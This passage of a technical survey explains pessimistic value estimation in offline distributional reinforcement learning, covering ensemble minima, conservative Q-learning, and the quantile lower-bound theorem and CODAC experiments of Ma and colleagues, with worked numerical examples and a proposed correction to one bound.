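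The result depends on whether the values are pooled before or after the highest ones are removed. In the example where C is too high, pooling first removes 12, 20 and 41, the last two of which come from C, and leaves an average of 4.75. Removing each head's highest value before pooling would keep C's 20 and give an average of 5.58. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose to pool first because it can remove more values from a head that greatly overestimates. In their experiments with two networks and four training runs, pooling first did best on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, but truncating first seemed better on the two-legged Walker2d.

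Truncation also penalizes spread across quantile levels, because the average that remains is a CVaR of the pooled distribution, at level 0.92 when the learner drops 8%. When all heads agree on the gamble (0, 0, 0, 0, 100), dropping the top three values still changes the estimate from 20 to 0. If all heads agree on a normal return distribution, dropping the top 8% lowers the mean by 0.16 standard deviations, and dropping 20% lowers it by 0.35. The method uses return randomness as a proxy for the risk of overestimation, and Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how the two are related.

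On five simulated robots, TQC had a higher average return than SAC and TD3, which both use the minimum of two heads. On Humanoid it scored 9,540, compared with 7,760 for SAC, though training took about three and a half times as long. The best number of quantiles to drop differed by robot: five per network on Hopper, two on Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, and none on HalfCheetah. Since no quantiles were dropped on HalfCheetah, the gain there, from 15,120 for TD3 to 18,090, must come from the quantile networks, their size or their number. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also treats this sensitivity to the number dropped as a weakness of the method. The weakness is more serious offline, where the learner cannot try several settings and keep the best.

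### How far a minimum lowers the estimate

If the heads have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, their minimum is on average below the true value by a multiple of σ that depends only on the number of heads. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use this to interpret the minimum as a lower confidence bound. Their approximate formula gives multiples of 0.88 for three heads and 1.56 for ten, close to the exact values of 0.85 and 1.54.

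The Bellman update accumulates this shift just as it does an overestimate, so if each minimum is too low by d, the fixed point is too low by γd/(1 − γ). The last column below assumes γ = 0.99 and an error of σ = 0.1 for each head at every state and action.

| Number of heads | Expected minimum, in units of σ | Bias of the fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56 | −5.6 |
| 3 | −0.85 | −8.4 |
| 10 | −1.54 | −15.2 |
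| 500 | −3.04 | −30.1 |

An error of 0.1 with three heads lowers every value by about 8.4. In *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Iwaki and Osogami (2026) prove a similar result for whole distributions and penalties that vary by quantile. If a rule lowers each quantile by between p and q after every backup, the quantiles at the fixed point are too low by between p/(1 − γ) and q/(1 − γ).

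Some of this bias is useful because it offsets the overestimation caused by choosing the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and each head has an independent error for each action. With one head, the highest estimate has a median of 1.50σ. If the learner first takes the minimum over heads for each action, that median falls to 0.65σ with two heads, 0.24σ with three and −0.02σ with four, so four heads are about right in this case. Evaluating a fixed policy involves no maximisation, so there is no such overestimation to offset and even two heads are too pessimistic.

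In a task that never ends, a uniform bias leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so taking the minimum over heads helps only if the heads disagree more about unfamiliar actions than about familiar ones. With three heads, the minimum lowers the value estimate by 0.08 per backup for an action with σ = 0.1 and by 0.42 for one with σ = 0.5. An and colleagues checked this condition on HalfCheetah data and found that, throughout training, the gap between the heads' mean and minimum was much larger for random actions than for actions from the policy that produced the data.

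The heads can also become too similar. On a dataset from a mediocre Hopper policy, the minimum rule needed 500 heads to learn stably. An and colleagues found that as the action moved away from the recorded one, the heads' estimates changed in the same way, which left some unfamiliar actions with almost no penalty. If the errors of every pair of heads have a correlation of 0.9, the expected gap between the minimum and the true value shrinks to √(1 − 0.9), or 0.32, times its value for independent errors, so the minimum of three heads lies on average only 0.27σ below the truth. Adding a training term that makes the heads less alike cut the required number to as little as a tenth. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) instead strengthens the penalty by using larger training batches.

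### The minimum as a worst case over a box

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) connects the minimum over heads to robust decision theory. For each action in a state, the heads' estimates span an interval from lowest to highest. Together, these intervals form a box of possible value tables, and the minimum over heads is the worst case over that box. This is why some papers call this minimum a robust Bellman operator. But the uncertainty set contains value estimates rather than models of the environment, so the result need not be the value of any possible environment.

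A box lets each action's value vary independently. Suppose one head values two actions at 10 and 0, another values them at 0 and 10, and the policy chooses each action half the time. The box allows both actions to be worth 0, so the worst case is 0, although each head estimates the policy's value at 5. Averaging over actions within each head and then taking the minimum across heads gives 5. Rectangularity causes excess pessimism in the same way, because the worst-case model can combine choices that could not occur together.

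Chenreddy and Delage compared the box with two smaller sets. One contains only weighted averages of whole heads, and the other is an ellipsoid that follows the correlations between actions. The table gives average scores in two small test problems, scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 a reference policy. For these scores, the ellipsoid covers 90% of the heads.

| Task and amount of data | Box (minimum) | Averages of heads | Ellipsoid |
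|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 records per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 1,000 records per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 records | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 records | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The shape of the set matters most when data are scarce. On the smallest RiverSwim dataset, an ellipsoid that covered all the heads scored 55, worse than one that left out a tenth of them. Chenreddy and Delage think leaving some out helps because it removes outlying heads. The rewards in these tests were clean, and the heads differed mainly because there was little data, so the gain does not show that the ellipsoid would withstand reward tampering.

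### Subtracting the spread, and where to subtract it

In the mean-minus-spread rule, β, rather than the number of heads, sets the strength of the penalty. With shared targets, the learner subtracts the spread in every Bellman update and trains all heads on the result. With independent targets, each head learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, and the learner subtracts the spread only when it improves its policy.

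*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that shared targets can raise an estimate instead of lowering it. A neural network extrapolates, so lowering its target for one recorded action can raise its estimate for another. Suppose the estimate for an action X falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in the target for a recorded action Y. Let the spread be 1 at X and 4 at the action that follows Y, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The shared target for Y falls by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which raises the estimate for X by 1.8. Subtracting the spread of 1 at X still leaves the estimate 0.8 too high.

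With independent targets, the learner first propagates each head's errors and then measures their spread. If the errors in the example are independent, the spread at X is √(1² + (0.45 × 4)²) = 2.06. A standard deviation can't be negative, so the penalty never becomes a bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved this difference for infinitely wide networks and a fixed policy. They also ran 1,000 small simulations with linear models and random data, and in 221 of them, shared targets raised at least one estimate while the updates still converged.

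MSG uses separate networks with independent targets and β values of 4 or 8. On the hardest navigation tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a large maze, it succeeded in about 72% of attempts with 64 networks and about 53% with four. The best earlier method that the MSG paper cites reached 40% and 48% on the two datasets. In the medium and large mazes, shared targets failed completely, whether the learner used the minimum or subtracted the spread. With four heads, the shared minimum matched MSG on simpler running tasks, but with 64 it became much worse on 7 of 12 datasets.

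Training 64 heads on one shared network ran at 88% of the speed of training a single head, compared with 11% for 64 separate networks. In the mazes, however, the shared version failed with most settings. When heads share most of their weights, even a large number of them may provide little independent information.

### Heads that share the same corrupted rewards

The main objection to using heads against corruption is that they usually learn from the same data. If an adversary has tampered with the rewards, every head learns the same wrong values, so comparing the heads doesn't reveal the tampering. In the earlier attack with C = 59, every head that estimates a mean converges, with enough data, to −2 for the good action L and 2 for the bad action R. An agent that acts on the minimum, mean or median over heads then chooses R.

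The formula that Ghasemipour and colleagues derived for infinitely wide networks supports this objection. In it, the recorded rewards affect only the average over heads, while the spread depends on the initial weights and on which states and actions the dataset contains. For a fixed policy, replacing every reward with a false one would therefore shift all the heads by the same amount and leave their disagreement unchanged. Finite networks will not follow this formula exactly, but it explains why an ensemble can detect a missing action and fail to detect a false reward.

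Even the disagreement about missing actions can disappear. Chenreddy and Delage note that heads with a common target can minimise their training loss by all making the same prediction, unless something such as early stopping or a penalty keeps them apart. The remaining spread then depends partly on how the learner was trained and for how long.

Each head can be trained on a separate part of the data. If a single faulty sensor or dishonest rater produced all the bad rewards, and its records fall into one of ten parts, nine heads remain clean. The tenth is an outlier and has little effect on the median. The minimum is robust only to estimates that are too high. It can tolerate nine such heads out of ten, but a single head whose estimate is too low can make the minimum too low.

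Splitting helps much less when the corruption is scattered. If 5% of rewards are corrupt at random, a part with 13 rewards is entirely clean with probability 0.51, and a part with 14 with probability 0.49. Most larger parts contain at least one corrupt reward, and a single reward of unlimited size can ruin a mean. For a single state and action, a learner can use parts of 13 or fewer rewards and take the median of their averages, known as the median of means. If an adversary may place 500 corrupt rewards anywhere among 10,000, the learner needs at least 1,001 parts of about ten rewards each. A neural network cannot learn a value function from ten records, so splitting data among whole heads works only when corruption is concentrated in a few sources.

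Splitting the data also makes each head less accurate. With a tenth of the data, each head's error is about √10, or 3.2, times as large. The minimum of ten such heads is on average 4.9 full-data standard errors below the true value. The median loses much less accuracy. With many parts and normal errors, its standard error is only about 25% larger than that of an average over all the data.

Independent targets are a disadvantage when the learner takes a median across heads, although they make a measure of uncertainty more reliable. Suppose each head's reward estimate is sound with probability 0.9 at each step, independently of the other steps and heads. If every head backs up its own values, the chance that all 20 of its reward estimates on a path are sound is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so most heads are wrong at the start of the path and the median fails. If the learner instead takes the median at every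 step and uses it as every head's next target, about nine in ten heads are sound at each step, and errors are much less likely to accumulate. Cleaning rewards before the backup is better than cleaning returns after it for the same reason.

Another option is to train the heads on rewards from different sources, such as separate groups of raters. Disagreement among the heads can then reveal errors that only some of the sources make, but not errors that all of them make, no matter how many heads the learner trains.

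### CVaR at every step and CVaR of the whole return

The learner also has to choose when to apply pessimism across quantile levels. It can learn the full return distribution and compute CVaR once at the end, or it can replace the next state's distribution with its CVaR in every backup. The second method estimates a nested CVaR, which generally differs from the CVaR of the total return.

Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability. It then chooses between a guaranteed reward of 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 12 with equal probability. Rewards are not discounted, and the CVaR level is 0.5.

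| Second choice | Possible returns | CVaR of the whole return | CVaR at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 4 | 4, 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble | 0, 12, 20, 32 | 6 | 0 |

The worst half of outcomes for the whole return are those in which the first coin pays 0. The gamble averages 6 over this half, so CVaR ranks it above the certain 4. The stepwise method is first applied to the second step alone, where the worst half of the gamble pays 0. It then takes the worst half of the first step as well, so it values the gamble at the return after two unlucky tosses, which happen together only a quarter of the time.

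The gap also makes the agent's plans inconsistent over time. An agent that maximises the CVaR of the whole return plans to gamble. If the first coin pays 0 and the agent recomputes CVaR for the remaining step, it gets 0 for the gamble and 4 for the safe option, so it abandons its plan. To carry out the plan, it must instead judge the second step by its mean, because a first payment of 0 already puts it in the worst half of outcomes. The right level of caution therefore depends on what has happened so far. The stepwise method uses the same criterion at every step, so it avoids this inconsistency and fits into a Bellman operator.

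Stepwise CVaR is often more pessimistic than CVaR of the whole return, but not always. Suppose a fair coin leads either to a certain loss of 10 or to a lottery that loses 100 with a probability of 4% and nothing otherwise. At level 0.5, the stepwise method values the lottery at −8. The certain loss is worse, so it makes up the worst half at the first step, and the stepwise value is −10. The worst half of the whole return includes the 2% chance of losing 100, so its CVaR is (0.02 × (−100) + 0.48 × (−10))/0.5 = −13.6. The stepwise value excludes the possible loss of 100 because the lottery has the higher value at the first step.

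The two-value operator of Achab and Neu keeps more of the distribution and still uses a Bellman update. In the first example, it represents the gamble at level 0.5 by the values 0 and 12, which loses no information. The backup then combines these values with the first coin and gives a low value of 6, which equals the CVaR of the whole return. On longer paths, the operator loses information, as in the endless coin process.

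## Lower bounds on every return quantile from a fixed dataset

An offline learner can count how often each action appears in each state of the dataset, instead of comparing heads. Conservative methods use these frequencies to set the penalty on rare actions, and they need only one critic.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training loss. Let π_D(a|s) be the share of action a among the records for state s, and let μ(a|s) be another set of action probabilities, such as those of the policy being evaluated. If y(s,a) is the Bellman target computed from the data, the learner minimises

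λ E_μ[Q(s,a)] + ½ E_D[(Q(s,a) − y(s,a))²].

The first average runs over recorded states with actions drawn from μ, and the second runs over the dataset. In a table, the learner can minimise each entry separately. Setting the derivative λμ + π_D(Q − y) to zero gives

Q(s,a) = y(s,a) − λ μ(a|s)/π_D(a|s).

Each backup lowers an action's estimated value in proportion to how much more often μ chooses the action than the dataset contains it. If λ is large enough, every Q(s,a) is below its true value with high probability.

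Kumar and colleagues considered this bound needlessly low, since evaluating a policy requires only its average value in each state. Their second version also raises the estimates for the recorded actions, which changes the shift to λ(μ/π_D − 1). The table shows both shifts for λ = 1 when μ is the evaluated policy and chooses each of two actions half the time.

| Action | Share in the data | First version | Second version |
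|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.56 | +0.44 |
| B | 0.1 | −5 | −4 |
| Average under the policy | | −2.78 | −1.78 |

The second version raises the estimate for A, so it no longer gives a lower bound for every action. It still gives one for the policy's average value, because it lowers that average by λ Σ(μ − π_D)²/π_D, which is never negative. The sum measures how far the policy departs from the data. Kumar and colleagues proved that the policy with the highest conservative value maximises its return in the model estimated from the data, minus a penalty. The penalty is λ/(1 − γ) times the same sum, averaged over the states the policy visits.

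In the practical algorithm, μ is proportional to exp(Q), so the penalty falls mainly on the actions with the highest current estimates. If action A has an estimate of 5 and action B has 8, μ gives B a probability of 0.95. B's probability in the dataset is only 0.1, so the penalty sharply lowers B's estimate and raises A's.

Kumar and colleagues added the penalty to QR-DQN for Atari games. Trained on 1% of the records from an earlier agent, the penalised version scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for plain QR-DQN. With 10% of the records, it had the best score in three of the five games tested. In a separate check on three tasks, its value estimates were lower than the returns its policies achieved, while the minimum over an ensemble tended to be too high.

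### What a bound on every quantile adds

A lower bound on the mean return gives a risk-averse agent little protection. Suppose a gamble returns 0 or 12 with equal probability, and a critic predicts a return of 5 with certainty. The predicted mean is below the true mean of 6, but the predicted CVaR at level 0.5 is 5, while the true CVaR is 0.

If every estimated quantile is below the corresponding true one, the estimated mean and the estimated CVaR at any level are also too low, because each is an average of quantiles. Ma and colleagues state this as a corollary of their main theorem. The corollary covers any weighted average of the quantiles with nonnegative weights, but not measures of spread, such as the standard deviation, which subtract one part of the distribution from another.

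### The conservative evaluation operator

Ma and colleagues call their method conservative distribution evaluation. It evaluates a fixed policy π by repeatedly fitting return distributions to Bellman targets, with a penalty on their quantiles. With the squared W₂ distance, the objective for one state-action pair is the average over all levels τ of

λc₀(s,a) q(τ) + (q(τ) − t(τ))².

Here q(τ) is the estimated quantile, t(τ) is the quantile of the target computed from the data, and c₀(s,a) sets how heavily the method penalises that pair. The derivative is zero when λc₀ + 2(q − t) = 0, so

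q(τ) = t(τ) − c(s,a), where c(s,a) = λc₀(s,a)/2.

Every quantile moves down by the same amount. The factor of one half appears because this objective, unlike that of conservative Q-learning, does not halve the squared error.

When the fitting loss is the p-th power of the Wₚ distance, with p > 1 and c₀ positive, the penalty lowers the estimate by (λc₀/p)^(1/(p − 1)). When p = 1, the loss has a slope of at most 1, so the penalty has no effect if λc₀ is below 1 and lowers the estimate without limit if λc₀ is above 1.

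Subtracting c(s,a) from the quantiles of a backup has the same effect as subtracting it from the reward. The conservative operator is therefore the ordinary distributional Bellman operator for a process with rewards r − c(s,a), where r and the transitions are estimated from the data. It is a γ-contraction for the same reason as before, and it has one fixed point. When c is positive, it is also a worst-case operator for rewards that may each be too high by up to c(s,a).

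Although one backup shifts all quantiles equally, the final distribution can have a different shape. Suppose an action leads to state X or Y with equal probability, the return is 5 either way, and there is no discounting or penalty on the first action. If the penalty c is 1 in X and 3 in Y, where data are scarcer, the learner predicts a return of 4 through X and 2 through Y. Its mean estimate falls by 2, but its CVaR at level 0.5 falls by 3. The distribution now represents estimation uncertainty as randomness in the return, so an agent that maximises CVaR penalises poorly known paths more heavily than one that maximises the mean.

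### The main theorem

To guarantee a lower bound, c must cover the error caused by limited data. Let n(s,a) be the number of records for a pair, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the permitted probability of failure. Ma and colleagues assume that the true return has a probability density of at least ζ over the whole range of possible returns. They bound the error in one backup of the true return distribution by

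Δ(s,a) = (1/ζ) √(5|S| log(4|S||A|/δ)/n(s,a)).

The proof first bounds the error in the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the return is at most x. The observed rewards contribute at most √(log(4|S||A|/δ)/(2n)), and the estimated transition probabilities contribute at most √(2|S| log(4|S||A|/δ)/n). The formula for Δ rounds up the sum of these terms. Dividing by ζ then converts the error in probability into an error in the quantile. If the density is 0.1, for example, an error of 0.01 in probability can move a quantile by 0.1.

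The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every true quantile exceeds its estimate by at least

min(c − Δ)/(1 − γ),

where the minimum runs over all state-action pairs. If c is at least Δ everywhere, every estimated quantile is a lower bound. For the squared distance, this means that λ must be at least 2Δ/c₀ for every pair.

The bound on the rewards and transitions does not depend on the policy, so it holds simultaneously for every policy that satisfies the density condition, including one the learner chose using the same data.

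### The upper bound should contain c + Δ

The theorem also includes a claim that the lower bound is tight. Under the second inequality in the October 2021 version, the true quantile exceeds the estimate by at most max(c − Δ)/(1 − γ). If c equals Δ at every pair, the limits in both inequalities are zero, so the estimated distribution would have to equal the true one.

Setting c = Δ cannot make the conservative value estimate equal the true value for every dataset, because Δ depends on the number of records but not on their contents. Suppose a single state has a true mean reward of 0.5, so its value is 5 at γ = 0.9. Two datasets of equal size have mean rewards of 0.52 and 0.48, and c = Δ = 0.05 for both. The conservative value estimates are (0.52 − 0.05)/0.1 = 4.7 and (0.48 − 0.05)/0.1 = 4.3, neither of which equals 5.

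The correct limit follows from a single backup of the true return distribution. With exact data, an ordinary backup would leave each quantile q unchanged. With limited data, its error is at most Δ in either direction, and the penalty then subtracts c. The new quantile q′ therefore satisfies

q − c − Δ ≤ q′ ≤ q − c + Δ.

The first backup thus lowers every quantile by between the smallest c − Δ and the largest c + Δ over all pairs. The operator preserves the order of distributions and multiplies a uniform shift by γ, so these limits accumulate over later backups as in the result of Iwaki and Osogami, which gives

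min(c − Δ)/(1 − γ) ≤ true quantile − estimate ≤ max(c + Δ)/(1 − γ).

The paper's appendix is consistent with this correction. Its proof of the main theorem includes a derivation of only the first inequality. The two-sided bound for one backup, with −c − Δ on one side and −c + Δ on the other, appears in a later proof, for the result on familiar and rare actions.

The lower bound still holds, but it is looser than the theorem claims. If c = Δ and Δ is the same for every pair, an estimated quantile can be too low by as much as 2Δ/(1 − γ). In the two-dataset example, this limit is 1, and the actual errors are 0.3 and 0.7.

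### How much data the guarantee requires

Take a small problem with ten states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. Returns can lie anywhere from 0 to 10. A density that is at least ζ over a range of width 10 must satisfy 10ζ ≤ 1, so ζ is at most 0.1. With 10,000 records for every pair,

Δ ≥ 10 × √(50 × log(1,600)/10,000) = 1.92.

The smallest penalty that guarantees a lower bound is c = Δ. Over repeated backups, it lowers every quantile by 1.92/(1 − 0.9), or about 19, which is almost twice the range of returns. Even an action whose data suggested the maximum return of 10 would have an estimate of about −9. Using 0 as the lower bound everywhere would be more accurate and require no data.

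| Records per pair | Δ, at least | Reduction in every quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.92 | 19.2 |
| 37,000 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 3,700,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

Reducing the shift to 1, a tenth of the range, takes about 3.7 million records per pair, or 74 million in all. A narrower range of returns doesn't help, because ζ can increase only in proportion as the range shrinks, so the shift remains the same share of the range. Lengthening the horizon to γ = 0.99 raises the requirement for a shift of a tenth of the range to about 370 million records per pair.

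A lower bound on the mean requires much less data. For a policy chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, limits the error of one backup to 0.18 with 10,000 records per pair. The total shift is then 1.8, and reducing it to 1 takes about 33,000 records per pair.

Part of the difference comes from allowing for every policy at once. The transition probabilities account for most of the error in Δ. With 10,000 records, they contribute 0.121 to the error in probability, while the rewards contribute 0.019. The formula also rounds the sum of 0.141 up to 0.192, but the shift would still be 14 without this rounding.

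These numbers show that the guarantee is weak, but the method may still choose well. In a task that never ends, if every pair has the same number of records and the same c, the penalty lowers all values equally, so the agent's choices stay the same.

### Returns with gaps or thin tails

The density condition excludes many ordinary tasks. Suppose an action returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The estimated median is 0 if 0 makes up 51% of the recorded returns, but 10 if it makes up 49%. An arbitrarily small error in probability can therefore move the quantile across the whole range. Games with fixed scores often have such gaps between possible returns, and a completely predictable return has no density because it takes only one value.

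Continuous rewards may not satisfy the condition either. Suppose a task never ends and each reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A return near 0 requires all the early rewards to be near 0, so the density falls to zero at the bottom of the range, and likewise at the top. No positive ζ satisfies the condition, so Δ is infinite. The condition does hold if the task ends after one such reward. The worked example's ζ = 0.1 is therefore the best possible case, and a real problem of that size would usually need more data than the table shows.

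### Penalties that are negative for familiar actions

The main theorem requires c₀ to be positive for every pair. To make the penalty larger for rare actions, Ma and colleagues propose

c₀(s,a) = μ(a|s)/π_D(a|s) − 1,

the same expression as in the second version of conservative Q-learning. It is negative for any action that the dataset contains more often than μ chooses it. A footnote in the paper resolves this by adding a constant that makes the smallest c₀ equal to 1. The training loss of CODAC, the practical algorithm built on this theory, leaves the constant out.

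Without a lower bound on every quantile, a policy's estimated mean can be too low while its estimated CVaR is too high. Suppose action A makes up 90% of the records and always returns 0, while action B makes up 10% and always returns 10. The policy chooses each action half the time. With λ = 1, c is −0.22 for A and 2 for B, and subtracting it from the returns gives estimates of 0.22 and 8. The policy's estimated mean is 4.11, below the true value of 5. But the worst half of its outcomes come from A, so its estimated CVaR at level 0.5 is 0.22, above the true value of 0.

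The constant is a uniform penalty, so omitting it does not change the agent's choices in a task that never ends. Without it, though, the learned quantiles are not guaranteed to be lower bounds.

The practical loss also replaces the squared distance with the quantile Huber loss, which changes what the penalty does. With the plain quantile loss, the penalised estimate balances where

share of targets below the estimate = τ − λc₀.

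The penalty therefore lowers the quantile level instead of subtracting a fixed amount from the value. With λc₀ = 0.2, the learner's estimate of the median is actually the quantile at level 0.3. For the slot machine that paid 10 in all three plays, this quantile is still 10, so the penalty doesn't change the median estimate even though three plays are very little data. At levels below 0.2, the quantile loss cannot balance the penalty, and the estimate falls without limit. The Huber version reduces the first problem because its loss is quadratic near the target. Choosing μ in proportion to the exponential of the estimates reduces the second, since an action's penalty then shrinks as its estimate falls.

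### The gap between familiar and rare actions

A lower bound can still lead to poor choices if it lowers the estimates for familiar actions more than those for rare ones. Ma and colleagues therefore claim a second property for the c₀ above. For a large enough λ, the average quantile under π_D minus the average under μ is at least as large in the conservative estimate as in the true distribution, at every quantile level and in every state. They call an operator with this property gap-expanding.

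The claim is correct for a single backup. Both averages start from the same targets, and the penalty lowers the average under μ by λ/2 times Σ(μ − π_D)²/π_D while leaving the average under π_D unchanged. If λ is large enough, this reduction exceeds any error from limited data.

It does not carry over to the fixed point in general, because later penalties can outweigh the first one. Suppose the dataset contains A in 60% of the records for a state and B in 40%, and the policy, which is also μ, chooses each half the time. The immediate penalty favours A over B by 0.21λ. But A leads to a state where the recorded shares are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the earlier table, and the policy again chooses both actions equally often, so its average penalty there is 0.89λ. B leads to a state where the policy almost matches the data, so the penalty is close to zero. Both states then lead back to the first one. At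 γ = 0.9, the later penalty lowers A by 0.8λ, so A loses 0.59λ relative to B overall, and increasing λ makes this loss larger.

This does not show up in the proof because the proof relies on two incompatible assumptions. It assumes a penalty strong enough to separate the two averages by four times the maximum return, but also that the penalised estimates stay within the range of possible returns. Clipping the estimates would enforce that range. With c₀ as above, a very large λ would then maximise the gap, but only by pushing estimates to the top of the range for familiar actions and to the bottom for rare ones. With the constant from the footnote, every estimate would fall to the bottom and the gap would disappear.

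Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem in their corresponding theorem for the mean by letting the learner choose a new λ in each iteration. The new penalty can then be large enough to outweigh those carried over from earlier backups. An algorithm with a constant λ does not have this guarantee.

### Missing actions and unequal amounts of data

Both theories assume that the dataset contains every action at least once in each recorded state. Ma and colleagues suggest assigning a small probability to missing actions, which avoids dividing by zero in the penalty. But the learner still has no reward or next state to compute a backup from, and Δ is infinite when n = 0. The theorem therefore doesn't cover absent actions, for which overestimation is the greatest danger. It does cover rare actions, but Δ can be very large for them. In the worked example, it is at least 192 for an action recorded once.

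The penalty also does not depend on how many records a state has, because c₀ depends only on the proportions of the actions. Two states with the same policy and the same recorded action shares, 0.9 and 0.1, receive the same penalty, even if one has 10,000 records and the other a million. The error bound Δ is ten times larger in the first state, so a λ large enough for that state is ten times larger than necessary for the second. A c₀ proportional to 1/√n would match the penalty to the error bound at every state-action pair, and the main theorem allows this choice.

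The quantile analysis also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. With a neural network, lowering one estimate can raise another, as with the shared targets of an ensemble. Kumar and colleagues extended their bound on the mean to linear models and an idealised class of neural networks, but Ma and colleagues do not extend their quantile bounds in this way.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the recorded rewards come from the true reward distribution. If someone has tampered with them, Δ bounds only the distance to the corrupted distribution, and the conservative quantiles may be higher than the true ones.

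## Conservative distributional methods in experiments

The lower-bound proofs apply to tables of states and actions. Ma and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks with CODAC (conservative offline distributional actor-critic), which they tested on simulated robots in 2021.

### How CODAC works

The critic in CODAC is a quantile network. It takes a state, an action and a level τ and outputs q_τ(s,a), its estimate of the return at that level. A second network, the actor, chooses the actions. Apart from the penalty, the method is a distributional version of soft actor-critic. In each training step, the learner does the following:

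1. It draws 32 random levels for its estimates and another 32 for the targets. For each recorded transition, the actor supplies a next action a′, and the targets are r + γq_τ′(s′,a′). The main loss is the quantile Huber loss, averaged over all 1,024 pairs of an estimate and a target.
2. It picks one of the 32 estimate levels at random and computes d = log Σ exp(q_τ(s,a)) minus the average of the recorded action's 32 quantiles. The sum runs over all actions a. The conservative penalty is proportional to d.
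3. It adjusts the actor to raise the average of the critic's quantiles, with soft actor-critic's usual bonus for varied behaviour. To maximise CVaR at level 0.1 instead of the mean, it averages only the quantiles at levels up to 0.1.

As in conservative Q-learning, minimising the first term of d (the log-sum-exp) mainly lowers the highest estimates, while the second term raises the estimate for the recorded action. Because robot actions are continuous, the learner estimates the sum from ten uniformly random actions and ten drawn from the actor, dividing each exponential by the probability density of drawing that action.

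The learner usually adjusts the penalty's strength, λ, during training. It adds λ(ωd − g) to the loss, where ω and g are fixed. It raises λ when d is above g/ω and lowers it when d is below.

This penalty differs from the one in the theory, which lowers every quantile of an action equally. Suppose action A always returns 5, action B returns 0 or 12 with equal probability, and the recorded action is a third one. At quantile levels below one half, 99% of the downward push falls on A, because 5 is higher than 0. At levels above one half, almost all of it falls on B. Lowering A's low quantiles reduces its advantage over B for an actor that maximises CVaR.

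### Navigation around a risky area

In Risky PointMass, a point moves across a unit square to a goal near one corner. The penalty at each step is the distance to the goal plus 0.1, and each step inside a circle in the middle has a 10% chance of a further penalty of 50. The dataset records a risk-neutral agent learning the task over 100 episodes. Ma and colleagues trained each offline method five times and ran 100 test episodes, so CVaR at level 0.1 is the average of the worst ten returns.

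The experiments compared CODAC with conservative Q-learning, which learns only the mean return, and with ORAAC (offline risk-averse actor-critic). Like CODAC, ORAAC learns a return distribution and maximises CVaR, but it avoids unfamiliar actions by imitating the recorded behaviour instead of penalising value estimates. The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs.

| Method | Mean return | CVaR at level 0.1 | Steps inside the circle |
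|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, maximising CVaR | −6.1 | −14.7 ± 1.0 | 0 |
| CODAC, maximising the mean | −8.6 | −52.0 ± 12.3 | 108 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −7.5 | −43.4 ± 10.6 | 93 |
| ORAAC | −10.7 | −64.1 ± 5.1 | 139 |

The version of CODAC that maximises CVaR learned to avoid the circle entirely, although the dataset contained no such policy. ORAAC did worst. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its imitation of the data, which include many poor attempts from early in training and come from an agent that ignored risk.

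The cautious policy also had the best mean. A step inside the circle loses 5 in reward on average, so the mean-maximising version lost about 5.4 per episode from its 108 steps there, while the detour lost about 2.9. An agent that maximised the true mean would therefore go round the circle too. The other methods were incautious and also failed at their own objective, perhaps because a mean depends heavily on large losses, which are rare in the data.

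The experiment provides little evidence for the conservative penalty. With ω = 0.01 and g = 10, the penalty grows only if d exceeds 1,000, while the average return is around −8. λ should therefore have fallen towards zero, and even its starting value of 1 gives the penalty a weight of only 0.01. Both versions of CODAC use these settings, so the gap between them comes from the actor's objective.

Risky Ant is a similar task for a four-legged robot. CVaR at level 0.1 was −687 for the version of CODAC that maximises CVaR, −847 for the version that maximises the mean, −1,247 for ORAAC and −1,887 for conservative Q-learning. The two CODAC versions differ by only about one standard error, but the one that maximises CVaR spent far fewer steps in the risky area, 348 compared with 936.

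### When maximising CVaR gives a worse CVaR

D4RL is a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots. Ma and colleagues made a risk-sensitive variant by adding random losses for dangerous movement to the rewards. The HalfCheetah robot, for example, has a 10% chance of losing 70 in reward at every step above a speed limit. The variant's nine datasets cover three robots and three sources of data: a fully trained policy ("expert"), a policy about half as good ("medium"), and everything recorded while training the medium policy ("mixed").

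The actor that maximised CVaR did better on CVaR at level 0.1 in five datasets, and the actor that maximised the mean did better in four. With five runs each, only two of these differences reach two standard errors, one in favour of each actor. The table shows those two datasets and Walker2d medium, which Ma and colleagues discuss as their example of unstable CVaR training.

| Dataset | CVaR after maximising CVaR | CVaR after maximising the mean |
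|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 239 ± 59 | 149 ± 79 |
| Walker2d, medium | 902 ± 492 | 1,159 ± 357 |
| Walker2d, expert | 1,889 ± 29 | 2,035 ± 40 |

On Walker2d medium, maximising CVaR also reduced the mean return from 1,537 to 1,121. Conservative Q-learning, which does not learn a distribution, had the best CVaR there, at 1,344.

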